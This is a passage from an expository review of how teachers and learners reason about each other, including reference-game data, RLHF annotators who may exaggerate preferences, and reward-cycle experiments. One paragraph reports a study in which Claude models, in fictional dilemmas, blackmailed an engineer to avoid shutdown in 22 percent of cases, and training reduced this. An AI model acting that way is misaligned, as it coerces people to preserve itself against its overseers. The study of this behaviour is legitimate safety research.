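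In a complex trial, the listener might see two green monsters, one in a red hat and one in a blue hat, and a robot in a red hat, and receive the message "green monster". Each monster has two true descriptions, so a listener who thinks the sender chooses among true messages at random can't tell which monster the sender means. A deeper listener reasons that "blue hat" would have identified the second monster uniquely, whereas "red hat" would also have fit the robot, so the sender probably means the monster in the red hat.

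Franke and Degen analyzed data from 51 listeners, who each completed 12 simple trials and 12 complex ones, mixed in with 42 others. The listeners chose the figure favored by this reasoning in 77 percent of simple trials and 57 percent of complex ones. In another experiment, 50 people chose which message to send, and they picked the favored one in 82 percent of simple trials and 53 percent of complex ones. Franke and Degen then used a statistical model to estimate how common each depth of reasoning was. The table gives the average estimates, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

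| Depth in Franke and Degen's count | Share of senders | Share of listeners |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% (4–21) | 30% (17–44) |
| 1 | 84% (74–94) | 56% (41–70) |
| 2 | 4% (0–10) | 14% (5–24) |

The listeners' choices were about 36 billion times as probable under a mixture of depths as under a model with 95 percent of listeners at depth 2, the depth that the rational speech act model assumes. For senders, the evidence mildly favored a model with 95 percent at depth 1 over an unrestricted mixture. These differences were not visible in the average choices, which the model with one depth for all senders and one for all listeners matched almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.997).

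Franke and Degen number the levels of depth differently from the park example because they start with a listener who only rules out false descriptions. Their depth-1 listener assumes that the sender chooses randomly among true messages, so this listener is equivalent to the park's literal learner. After seeing a walk on the pavement, their depth-2 listener would give "allowed" a probability of 1/4. The pragmatic learner, who gives it 1/5, is deeper than any listener they considered. Most of their senders would walk on the grass two-thirds of the time when it is allowed. Only the 4 percent at depth 2 match the pedagogic walker, who does so three-quarters of the time.

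These shares may not carry over to demonstrations, where people watch actions instead of reading messages. Franke and Degen also assumed that each person reasoned at the same depth throughout and that everyone was equally prone to error. *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task May Not Be the Result of Successful Reasoning* (2023) argues that researchers should also ask participants how they reached their answers. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gives little reason to expect greater depth, however, since it finds that listeners new to these games show no robust tendency toward the deeper reasoning.

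### Machines that teach and learn

In their 2022 block-stacking task, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues paired each of two kinds of simulated teacher, naive and pedagogical, with each of two kinds of learner. During training, pedagogical teachers and pragmatic learners earned an extra reward when they could infer their own goal from their own movements. When one arrangement of blocks could satisfy two goals, a naive teacher's demonstrations left the goal ambiguous 64 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for a pedagogical teacher's. The table shows how often learners inferred the teacher's goal.

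| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 31% | 75% |
| Naive, pragmatic | 61% | 76% |
| Pedagogical, literal | 50% | 80% |
| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 69% | 85% |

With 100 demonstrations, the best pairing of teacher and learner reached 89 percent of the goals, compared with 50 percent for the worst. However, these results don't measure the effect of a mismatch in depth, because neither the teacher nor the learner had a model of the other. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues leave such models to future work.

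Mu and colleagues varied reasoning depth directly in agents built from language models. An agent at depth 0 treats its partner as part of the surroundings, one at depth 1 expects a partner at depth 0, and one at depth 2 expects a partner at depth 1. In the simplest game, two agents repeatedly chose A or B and scored only if they chose differently. Pairs one level apart always earned the maximum of 75 points, while pairs at the same depth or two levels apart averaged between 0 and 22. In a simulated kitchen with a limit of 100 steps, pairs one level apart averaged 44 to 51 steps, and the other pairs averaged 84 to 100.

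More depth didn't help by itself, and two agents at depth 2 did about as badly as two at depth 0. If an agent at depth 0 favors A, an agent at depth 1 expects this and chooses B. An agent at depth 2 expects its partner to choose B and chooses A, so it collides with an agent at depth 0. A mismatch does less harm in teaching, where the walker and the learner have different jobs. In the park, a gap of two levels makes the learner too sure or not sure enough, but it doesn't reverse the message.

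In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) examined whether language models reason about what the learner knows. The teacher saw a map of connected points with rewards, and the route of a simulated learner who knew only some of the connections. It then revealed one connection to help the learner find a better route. The best teacher infers from the route which connections the learner probably doesn't know, and reveals the one that would raise the learner's reward most on average. A simpler rule is to reveal a connection between points with high rewards.

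Some human teachers reasoned about the learner, while others used simple rules. The choices of most language models best fit a teacher who reasons about the learner, though results were more mixed for a few models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Haiku 4.5. In an earlier study, asking people to mark three connections that the learner might not know improved their later teaching. Language models could mark such connections when asked, but this did not reliably improve their teaching and sometimes made it worse.

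Newer models have replaced the ones tested. The task distinguishes only between a teacher who models the learner and one who doesn't. The simulated learner never considered why the teacher had chosen a connection, so the teacher had no reason to consider how the learner would interpret that choice.

*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which a speaker reveals one feature of a target object per turn and the listener replies with the objects that remain possible. The pair loses if the listener ever excludes the target, so a listener who overestimates how deeply the speaker reasons could lose the game in one turn.

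### Choosing a depth for the learner

A learner who doesn't know the teacher's depth could assume a shallow one. Suppose walkers are equally likely to have depth 0, 1 or 2. On average, a learner who always assumes depth 1 loses 0.014 compared with one who knows each walker's depth. The average loss is 0.027 for a learner who always assumes depth 0 and 0.031 for one who always assumes depth 2.

The learner could instead treat depth as unknown, as it does stance. With equal probabilities for the three depths, a walk on the pavement lowers the probability of "allowed" to 11/47, or 0.23. The average loss is then 0.012, hardly better than always assuming depth 1. The worst-case loss improves more, falling from 0.037 to 0.019. A designer who expects many literal walkers has more reason to use a distribution over depths, though the mixture that Milli and Dragan tried on real routes did not improve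 the learner's accuracy.

With repeated interaction, the learner can also estimate a particular teacher's depth. Mu and colleagues built an agent that predicts what partners at depths 0, 1 and 2 would do, then favors the depths whose predictions have been most accurate. In one version, each wrong prediction multiplies a depth's weight by about 0.37, so three mistakes leave it with 5 percent of its original weight. They report that the agent coordinates well with different types of partner.

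Estimating a partner's reasoning depth works best when different depths lead to different choices. A simple reference trial can't separate listeners at depths 1 and 2, since both favor the same figure. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) introduces games that separate the depths and uses them to estimate the depth of four language models on a scale up to 10. The partner's depth also has to stay the same long enough to estimate. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) hypothesizes that people change depth during a repeated game while language models keep theirs.

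In the park, a learner watching someone walk where grass is allowed can expect to need 21 to 23 walks to tell depth 0 from depth 1 at odds of 20 to 1, provided the walker still thinks there is something to teach each time. Telling depth 1 from depth 2 would take about 134 to 148 walks, because walkers at those depths take the grass at similar rates, 75 and 83 percent of the time. A learner who confuses depths 1 and 2 loses less than 0.01 per walk, so finding out whether someone is teaching helps much more than finding out how deeply a teacher reasons.

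## Whether people who train AI systems report or teach

Companies that build language models pay people, called annotators, to compare a model's answers or write answers for it to imitate. Annotators might simply report which answer they prefer, without trying to teach the model. But they often know that a model will learn from their work, so they might choose answers based on what they want it to learn.

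### How preference training works

In preference training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator sees two answers to the same question and picks one. A program called a reward model learns from many such choices to give every answer a number for how much people value it. It assumes that the probability of picking answer A over answer B depends on the gap between their values:

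P(A over B) = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−(value of A − value of B))]

This is the logistic function. For two options, it is the same as the noisily rational model with β = 1. People pick A 50 percent of the time when the gap is 0, 73 percent when it is 1, and 88 percent when it is 2. Training adjusts the values to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The language model then learns to produce answers with high values.

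Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that a poor model of how people choose can lead to a poor estimate of what they value. In the standard model, the annotator is a literal demonstrator, whose choices depend only on how good the two answers are.

### An annotator who exaggerates

Suppose an annotator slightly prefers an honest answer to a flattering one, with a true gap of 0.5. If the annotator only reports this preference, they will pick the honest answer 62 percent of the time.

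A pedagogic annotator also cares about what the learner will conclude. Suppose the learner starts with even odds on whether the honest answer is better or worse by 0.5. Its belief that the honest answer is better will rise to 0.62 if the annotator picks that answer and fall to 0.38 if the annotator picks the other. If raising that belief from 0 to 1 is worth about 2 points to the annotator, the difference between 0.62 and 0.38 adds about 0.5 to the gap between the two answers. The annotator now picks the honest answer 73 percent of the time, and a reward model trained on the assumption that annotators only report their preferences will estimate a gap of 1.0, twice the true one.

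A reward model can rank answers wrongly when annotators exaggerate only the preferences they want to teach. Exaggerating every preference by the same factor would leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose an annotator prefers honest answers to flattering ones by 0.5 but reports 1.0, and prefers short answers to long ones by 0.8 and reports 0.8. If these values add, the annotator prefers a short, flattering answer to a long, honest one by 0.3, but the reward model scores the long, honest one higher by 0.2.

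The 73 percent has at least three possible explanations, because the annotator's choices depend only on β × (true gap + teaching bonus):

| Explanation | β | True gap | Teaching bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger preference | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Less noise | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Exaggeration | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

No number of comparisons like these can separate the three explanations, so the true gap is not identifiable from them.

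Comparing annotators helps only partly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes models that give each annotator their own β. If two annotators share the same values and one picks the better answer more consistently, such a model gives that person a higher β, although the person may be exaggerating. The paper also discusses choosing which annotator to ask in order to learn the most from each comparison. In the example, a comparison by someone with a β of 2 appears to carry more than three times as much information about the gap as one by someone with a β of 1. A program that chose annotators this way could send most of the work to people who exaggerate.

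Like the teacher in the park, an annotator who tracked the learner's progress would teach less as it learned more. They would pick the honest answer 67 percent of the time once the learner assigned a 90 percent probability to that answer being better, and 63 percent of the time once that probability reached 99 percent. But an annotator who doesn't know what the reward model has learned can't adjust to it and may keep exaggerating.

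### Following a guideline and trying to win

Annotators can depart from their own preferences for reasons other than teaching. They may be following a guideline or trying to outweigh other annotators.

| What the annotator is doing | What would change their choices |
|---|---|
| Reporting a preference | A change in what they like |
| Following a guideline | A change in the guideline |
| Teaching | Finding out that the model has already learned the point |
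| Trying to outweigh others | Finding out that the others agree with them |

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first during training data collection, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. An annotator who followed both instructions could rank a detailed answer to a dangerous question above a refusal in training and below it in the evaluation, without changing their mind about either. The people who write a guideline may well be trying to teach the model something, but an annotator who follows it needn't be thinking about the model.

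*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives an example of an annotator who tries to outweigh others. Three people rate an answer, and the final score is their average. One thinks the answer deserves a 3 and suspects that the other two will each give it a 6. An honest 3 would produce an average of 5, but a 0 would lower it to 4, closer to the score this person thinks is right. A teacher might also give an extreme rating, but to correct the learner's beliefs rather than to offset someone else's vote.

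Most research on annotators who misreport their preferences concerns what they could gain from it. A classic result from the 1970s shows that every reasonable voting rule sometimes gives people a reason to misreport. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that this also applies to ordinary preference training when annotators disagree for reasons that the reward model can't see. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that two methods designed for annotators with diverse preferences can be manipulated. With one of them, a single strategic annotator can in the worst case reduce the benefit of the trained model to almost nothing, even though a nearly ideal model was possible.

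These proofs don't show that annotators behave this way. Annotators would have to care about the result, know roughly how the company combines their ratings, and guess what other people will say. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that existing methods for weighting annotators largely assume truthful reports, and it belongs to a body of work on incentives for telling the truth. Such incentives wouldn't necessarily stop a teacher from exaggerating, since the teacher may see an exaggerated choice as the most truthful way to get a point across.

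### Writing answers for a model to imitate

Some annotators write complete answers, and the language model learns to produce similar text. These writers do the task that the model will later do, but they aren't literal demonstrators, because a literal demonstrator acts to achieve a goal of their own, such as getting home. If the question is "What did you do at the weekend?", a writer who went fishing won't say so. They will write what a model should say, perhaps that it is a computer program and doesn't have weekends. An observer who took the answer as evidence about the writer's own life or opinions would be wrong.

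If the task is simply to write a good answer for a model, then a writer who does this without thinking about training is a literal demonstrator of that task. This view is reasonable for many answers. When someone asks for the capital of France, for instance, there is little to teach beyond the right answer. The view is less reasonable when several answers would serve the user equally well and the writer picks one for what the model will learn from it. For example, a writer might explain why they are declining a request, even though a short refusal would satisfy the user, because they want the model to apply the same reason elsewhere.

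When a training example contains a refusal and an explanation, a model that only imitates will copy both. That does no harm if the explanation belongs in the answer. But if the writer included it only to teach the model, the model may learn to give long explanations to users who don't need them.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of training text can matter. They trained versions of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to behave better in fictional dilemmas, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The original model misbehaved 22 percent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced this only to 15 percent. When the assistant's answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

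They then used a smaller set of examples in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. This reduced misbehavior to about 1 percent, even though the assistant in these examples never faced a dilemma itself. A model drafted the advice and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Without the rewriting, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent.

A learner can thus learn very different amounts from two sets of examples that show the same good behavior. This fits the earlier finding that a learner can benefit from teaching without expecting it, since ordinary training on text doesn't include a model of why the author wrote it. But rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways besides adding reasons. The texts also came from language models following detailed instructions, so the experiment can't show whether human writers teach without being asked.

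### Rewards and punishments as messages

The best evidence that people treat the feedback they give as a lesson comes from experiments with virtual dogs. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways a learner could treat a biscuit given as feedback. A reward-maximizing learner tries to collect as many biscuits as possible, while a signal-reading learner takes a biscuit to mean that it made the right move and uses Bayes' rule to infer what the teacher wants it to do.

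The difference matters when a task has several steps. Suppose a dog's owner gives it a biscuit worth 1 point for each step along a path toward the house, and a scolding worth −0.5 for each step back. A dog that treats the feedback as a signal will learn to walk to the house, but one that maximizes reward will do better by stepping forward and back forever, because each round trip earns it half a point. Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle. Someone who thought of feedback as an incentive would avoid creating one.

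In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on 24 single moves by dogs in a garden, on a scale from an electric shock to a few treats. The dogs were supposed to reach the house by a path without entering the flowerbeds. Ho and colleagues also asked which combinations of punishments and rewards a dog would like overall, so that they could judge longer cycles of moves by each person's own view of what a dog enjoys. Thirty-six of the 39 people created at least one positive reward cycle, a loop of moves for which the feedback is positive overall. With each move scored from −1 to 1, a dog that walked most of the path, cut back through the flowerbeds and returned to the start would have earned an average of 1.2 points per lap.

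People might think of praise as a message but of a biscuit as a reward. To check, Ho and colleagues gave 40 more people a scale with only physical rewards and punishments, and another 40 a scale with only praise and scolding. The results were almost the same, with 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second creating cycles.

However, only 15 of the original 39 people signaled which moves were correct. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path and punished any step into the flowerbeds, whichever way the dog was going, which neither theory had predicted. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people don't design feedback as an incentive than that they all use it as the same kind of signal.

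In a later experiment, 180 people each trained one virtual dog over ten simulated days and could earn a bonus if it learned to go into the house. Some dogs treated rewards as signals, while others tried to maximize them. People successfully taught the first kind. The reward-maximizing dogs learned to stay on the path, but generally kept collecting rewards there instead of going into the house. People could have fixed this by giving smaller rewards along the way, but those with reward-maximizing dogs reduced their rewards no more than the others did. They gave slightly larger rewards to the dogs that were best at planning how to exploit them. Formal models of teaching assume that teachers adapt their lessons to the learner, but these people taught without doing so.

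MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, studied whether trainers respond to a learner's progress. Many earlier methods assumed that feedback on an action depends only on the behavior the trainer wants. MacGlashan and colleagues found that it also depends on what the learner currently does. We would expect this of a teacher who praises improvement, but a person who simply judged each action against what they had come to expect might do the same.

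Language-model annotators may think about their choices in a similar way, but the dog experiments can't establish this. Participants knew their job was to train a dog, whereas annotators may think they are filling in a survey. Positive reward cycles also require a task with several steps. Ho and colleagues note that their two theories make the same predictions when a learner makes only one choice, and most preference training for language models compares single answers.

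### What silence means

Even when a person is certainly teaching, the learner may not know which teaching strategy they are using. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, studied trainers who could reward an action, punish it or do nothing. Some trainers reward correct actions and ignore wrong ones, so no response means the action was wrong. Others only punish wrong actions, so no response from them means the action was correct.

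In the model that Loftin and colleagues propose, the trainer misjudges an action with a small probability ε. The trainer stays silent with probability μ⁺ after an action that seems correct, and μ⁻ after one that seems wrong:

P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε) × μ⁺ + ε × μ⁻

P(silence | wrong) = ε × μ⁺ + (1 − ε) × μ⁻

Suppose ε is 5 percent and the trainer mostly gives rewards, with μ⁺ at 0.1 and μ⁻ at 0.9. The probability of silence is then 14 percent after a correct action and 86 percent after a wrong one. If a learner starts with even odds and the trainer stays silent, it should lower the probability that the action was correct to 14 percent. If the trainer mostly punishes, with μ⁺ and μ⁻ reversed, silence should raise that probability to 86 percent.

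The learner can treat μ⁺ and μ⁻, the probabilities that the trainer stays silent after a right or wrong action, as latent variables. Once explicit rewards and punishments have shown it the right action in some situations, it can check whether the trainer tends to stay silent after right or wrong actions there, and use that to interpret silence elsewhere. In tests with people, learners that did this needed less feedback than learners that treated feedback as a numerical score.

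Training strategies varied a great deal between groups. Loftin and colleagues recruited volunteers from a university and from online groups about dog training, and asked them to train a virtual dog to chase away rats. In 125 of 227 sessions, the trainer mostly rewarded correct actions and ignored mistakes, while in 93 the trainer usually responded to both. But among paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, trainers usually responded to both in 446 of 519 sessions. This was the most common strategy whether the learner looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. A program that had learned from the volunteers how to interpret silence would therefore misinterpret it from many of the paid workers.

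This is close to inferring a stance, but everyone in these sessions was trying to teach, so the hidden variable is how a person teaches.

### Whether people act differently when a machine is learning

If annotators teach, their choices should change when they believe a machine will learn from those choices. The evidence on this is mixed, and none of it comes from people comparing a language model's answers.

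Loftin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which trainers gave much the same feedback whether they believed a virtual agent could learn or believed they were critiquing a fixed performance. This suggests that people may judge a performance the same way regardless of the audience. They may also use a teaching style out of habit, even when they have nobody to teach.

In bargaining experiments, by contrast, people did teach the AI. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Rejecting an unfair offer therefore costs the second player money. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, told some participants that their responses would train an AI to make proposals. Across five experiments, these participants changed their behavior to teach the AI to be fair, whether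 or not they stood to benefit. They kept up the new behavior when they played again, knowing that their choices would no longer train an AI.

In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) tested whether people who train an AI plan ahead. According to their university, Washington University in St. Louis, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and the researchers didn't ask them about their motives. Some participants trained an AI that would later respond to their own proposals. Accepting unfair offers would have earned them money and taught the AI to accept such offers from them later. They rejected unfair offers anyway, which is evidence against both selfish strategy and careful planning of what the AI would learn. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation.

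To teach a machine, people also have to understand that it is learning. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI but didn't read the explanation of how it would use them. They behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the explanation rejected more unfair offers. Participants chose whether to read it, so the readers may have cared more about fairness to begin with. Either way, the data combines choices from people who change their behavior for the AI and people who don't, as in the mixture models of stance.

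Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite the 2024 and 2025 papers as evidence that annotators adjust their answers when they believe they are shaping a system. But rejecting an unfair offer differs from judging an answer because it costs money and expresses a strong social norm, whereas choosing between two summaries of an article may do neither.

Music recommendations come closer to everyday ratings. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people listen to songs on a music player built for the study. Participants first listened as they would on their usual service. In the next session, they each read one of three descriptions of how the player learned their tastes. People who read that it relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people who read that it relied mainly on listening time.

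Cen and colleagues also told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. This half behaved differently from the rest on almost every measure, which suggests they weren't just doing what the instructions seemed to ask for. In a survey afterward, nearly half of the participants said they try to steer the services they use. Some ignore songs they like so that the service won't play too many similar ones. A program that took this as a lack of interest would get their tastes wrong.

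These listeners were teaching a program about themselves and hoped to enjoy the results. A paid annotator may never use the model they help train, and may have much less reason to make the effort.

### How the question changes the answer

Changing only the question can also change an annotator's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues demonstrated this with a game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 point per coin and gains 50 points for reaching a goal. Participants learned these rewards, then compared short clips of the vehicle.

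Suppose one clip shows the vehicle making three moves away from the goal and picking up two coins, for a total of −1. Another shows it making three moves straight toward the goal without reaching it, for a total of −3. Under the logistic model, a person who judges by points won during the clip should prefer the detour 88 percent of the time. But the vehicle then needs three more moves to get back to where it started, so the detour adds six moves to the trip for two coins and leaves it 4 points worse off than the direct route. A person who values moves, coins and goals in the same way but judges by the quality of the decisions should prefer the direct route 98 percent of the time.

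Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people use one standard or the other. Showing the relevant score beside each clip worked for both standards, as did teaching people to calculate it. Rewording the question worked only in some cases. When people learned a standard in one game and then judged clips from another, the training carried over only for the simpler standard, points won during the clip. The researchers suspect the harder calculation had tired people out.

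Training people to fit a model more closely didn't always help a program learn from them. People trained to judge the quality of decisions produced better data for a program based on that model. People trained to count the points won during the clip followed that standard more closely than an untrained group did, but a program based on it did comparatively poorly with their data. As with the routes in the color game, a model that predicts people's choices better isn't necessarily better for inferring their rewards.

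Some annotators may have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up an opinion on the spot or understand the same question differently. In two sets of annotations, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If inconsistency were only random noise, removing these people should have changed the averages less. But a filter like this can't separate reporters from teachers, because someone who exaggerates the same point every time will look consistent and pass.

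### How to measure an annotator's stance

A limited search found no study that directly measures whether people who rate or write text for language models are reporting or teaching. Such a study could borrow Cen and colleagues' design and vary what annotators believe about the learner while keeping the answers, guideline and pay the same.

One group would learn that researchers will count their choices but won't train anything on them. A second would learn that their choices will train a model that has no information yet about which answers people prefer. A third would learn that their choices will train a model already trained on thousands of similar comparisons. With the numbers from the earlier example, annotators who only report would pick the honest answer 62 percent of the time in every group. Annotators who teach would pick it 62 percent of the time in the first group, 73 percent in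 the second and about 63 percent in the third. About 290 independent comparisons per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 62 and 73 percent. In practice the study would need more, because choices by the same person aren't independent.

A difference between the groups could still mean that people take more care when a model is learning, which would look like a higher β. To rule this out, the researchers could tell some annotators that the model has already learned to be honest but not to be brief, and tell others the reverse. Extra care should make choices more consistent on both topics, whereas teaching should do so mainly on the topic the model hasn't learned.

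Annotators might take the remark about honesty as a hint about what the researchers want, and follow it as they would a guideline. A comparison group should therefore hear the same facts about the model but know that their choices won't train it. The researchers could also vary what they tell annotators about how other people voted, to check whether annotators try to outweigh those votes.

The bargaining experiments suggest two precautions. Since people kept up their new behavior after the training ended, each person should be in only one group, or should first do the comparisons without a learner. Since many people don't read explanations, everyone should, before starting, answer a few questions about what will happen to their choices.

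The same approach would work for people who write answers. Researchers could ask two groups of writers to answer a user's question as a model should. They would tell the first group that the answer is only for that user, and the second that a model will also learn from it. If the second group added reasons, examples or warnings that the user didn't need, those additions would be evidence of teaching. Researchers could then train one model on each set of answers and test whether the additions helped the model learn the point or only made its answers longer.
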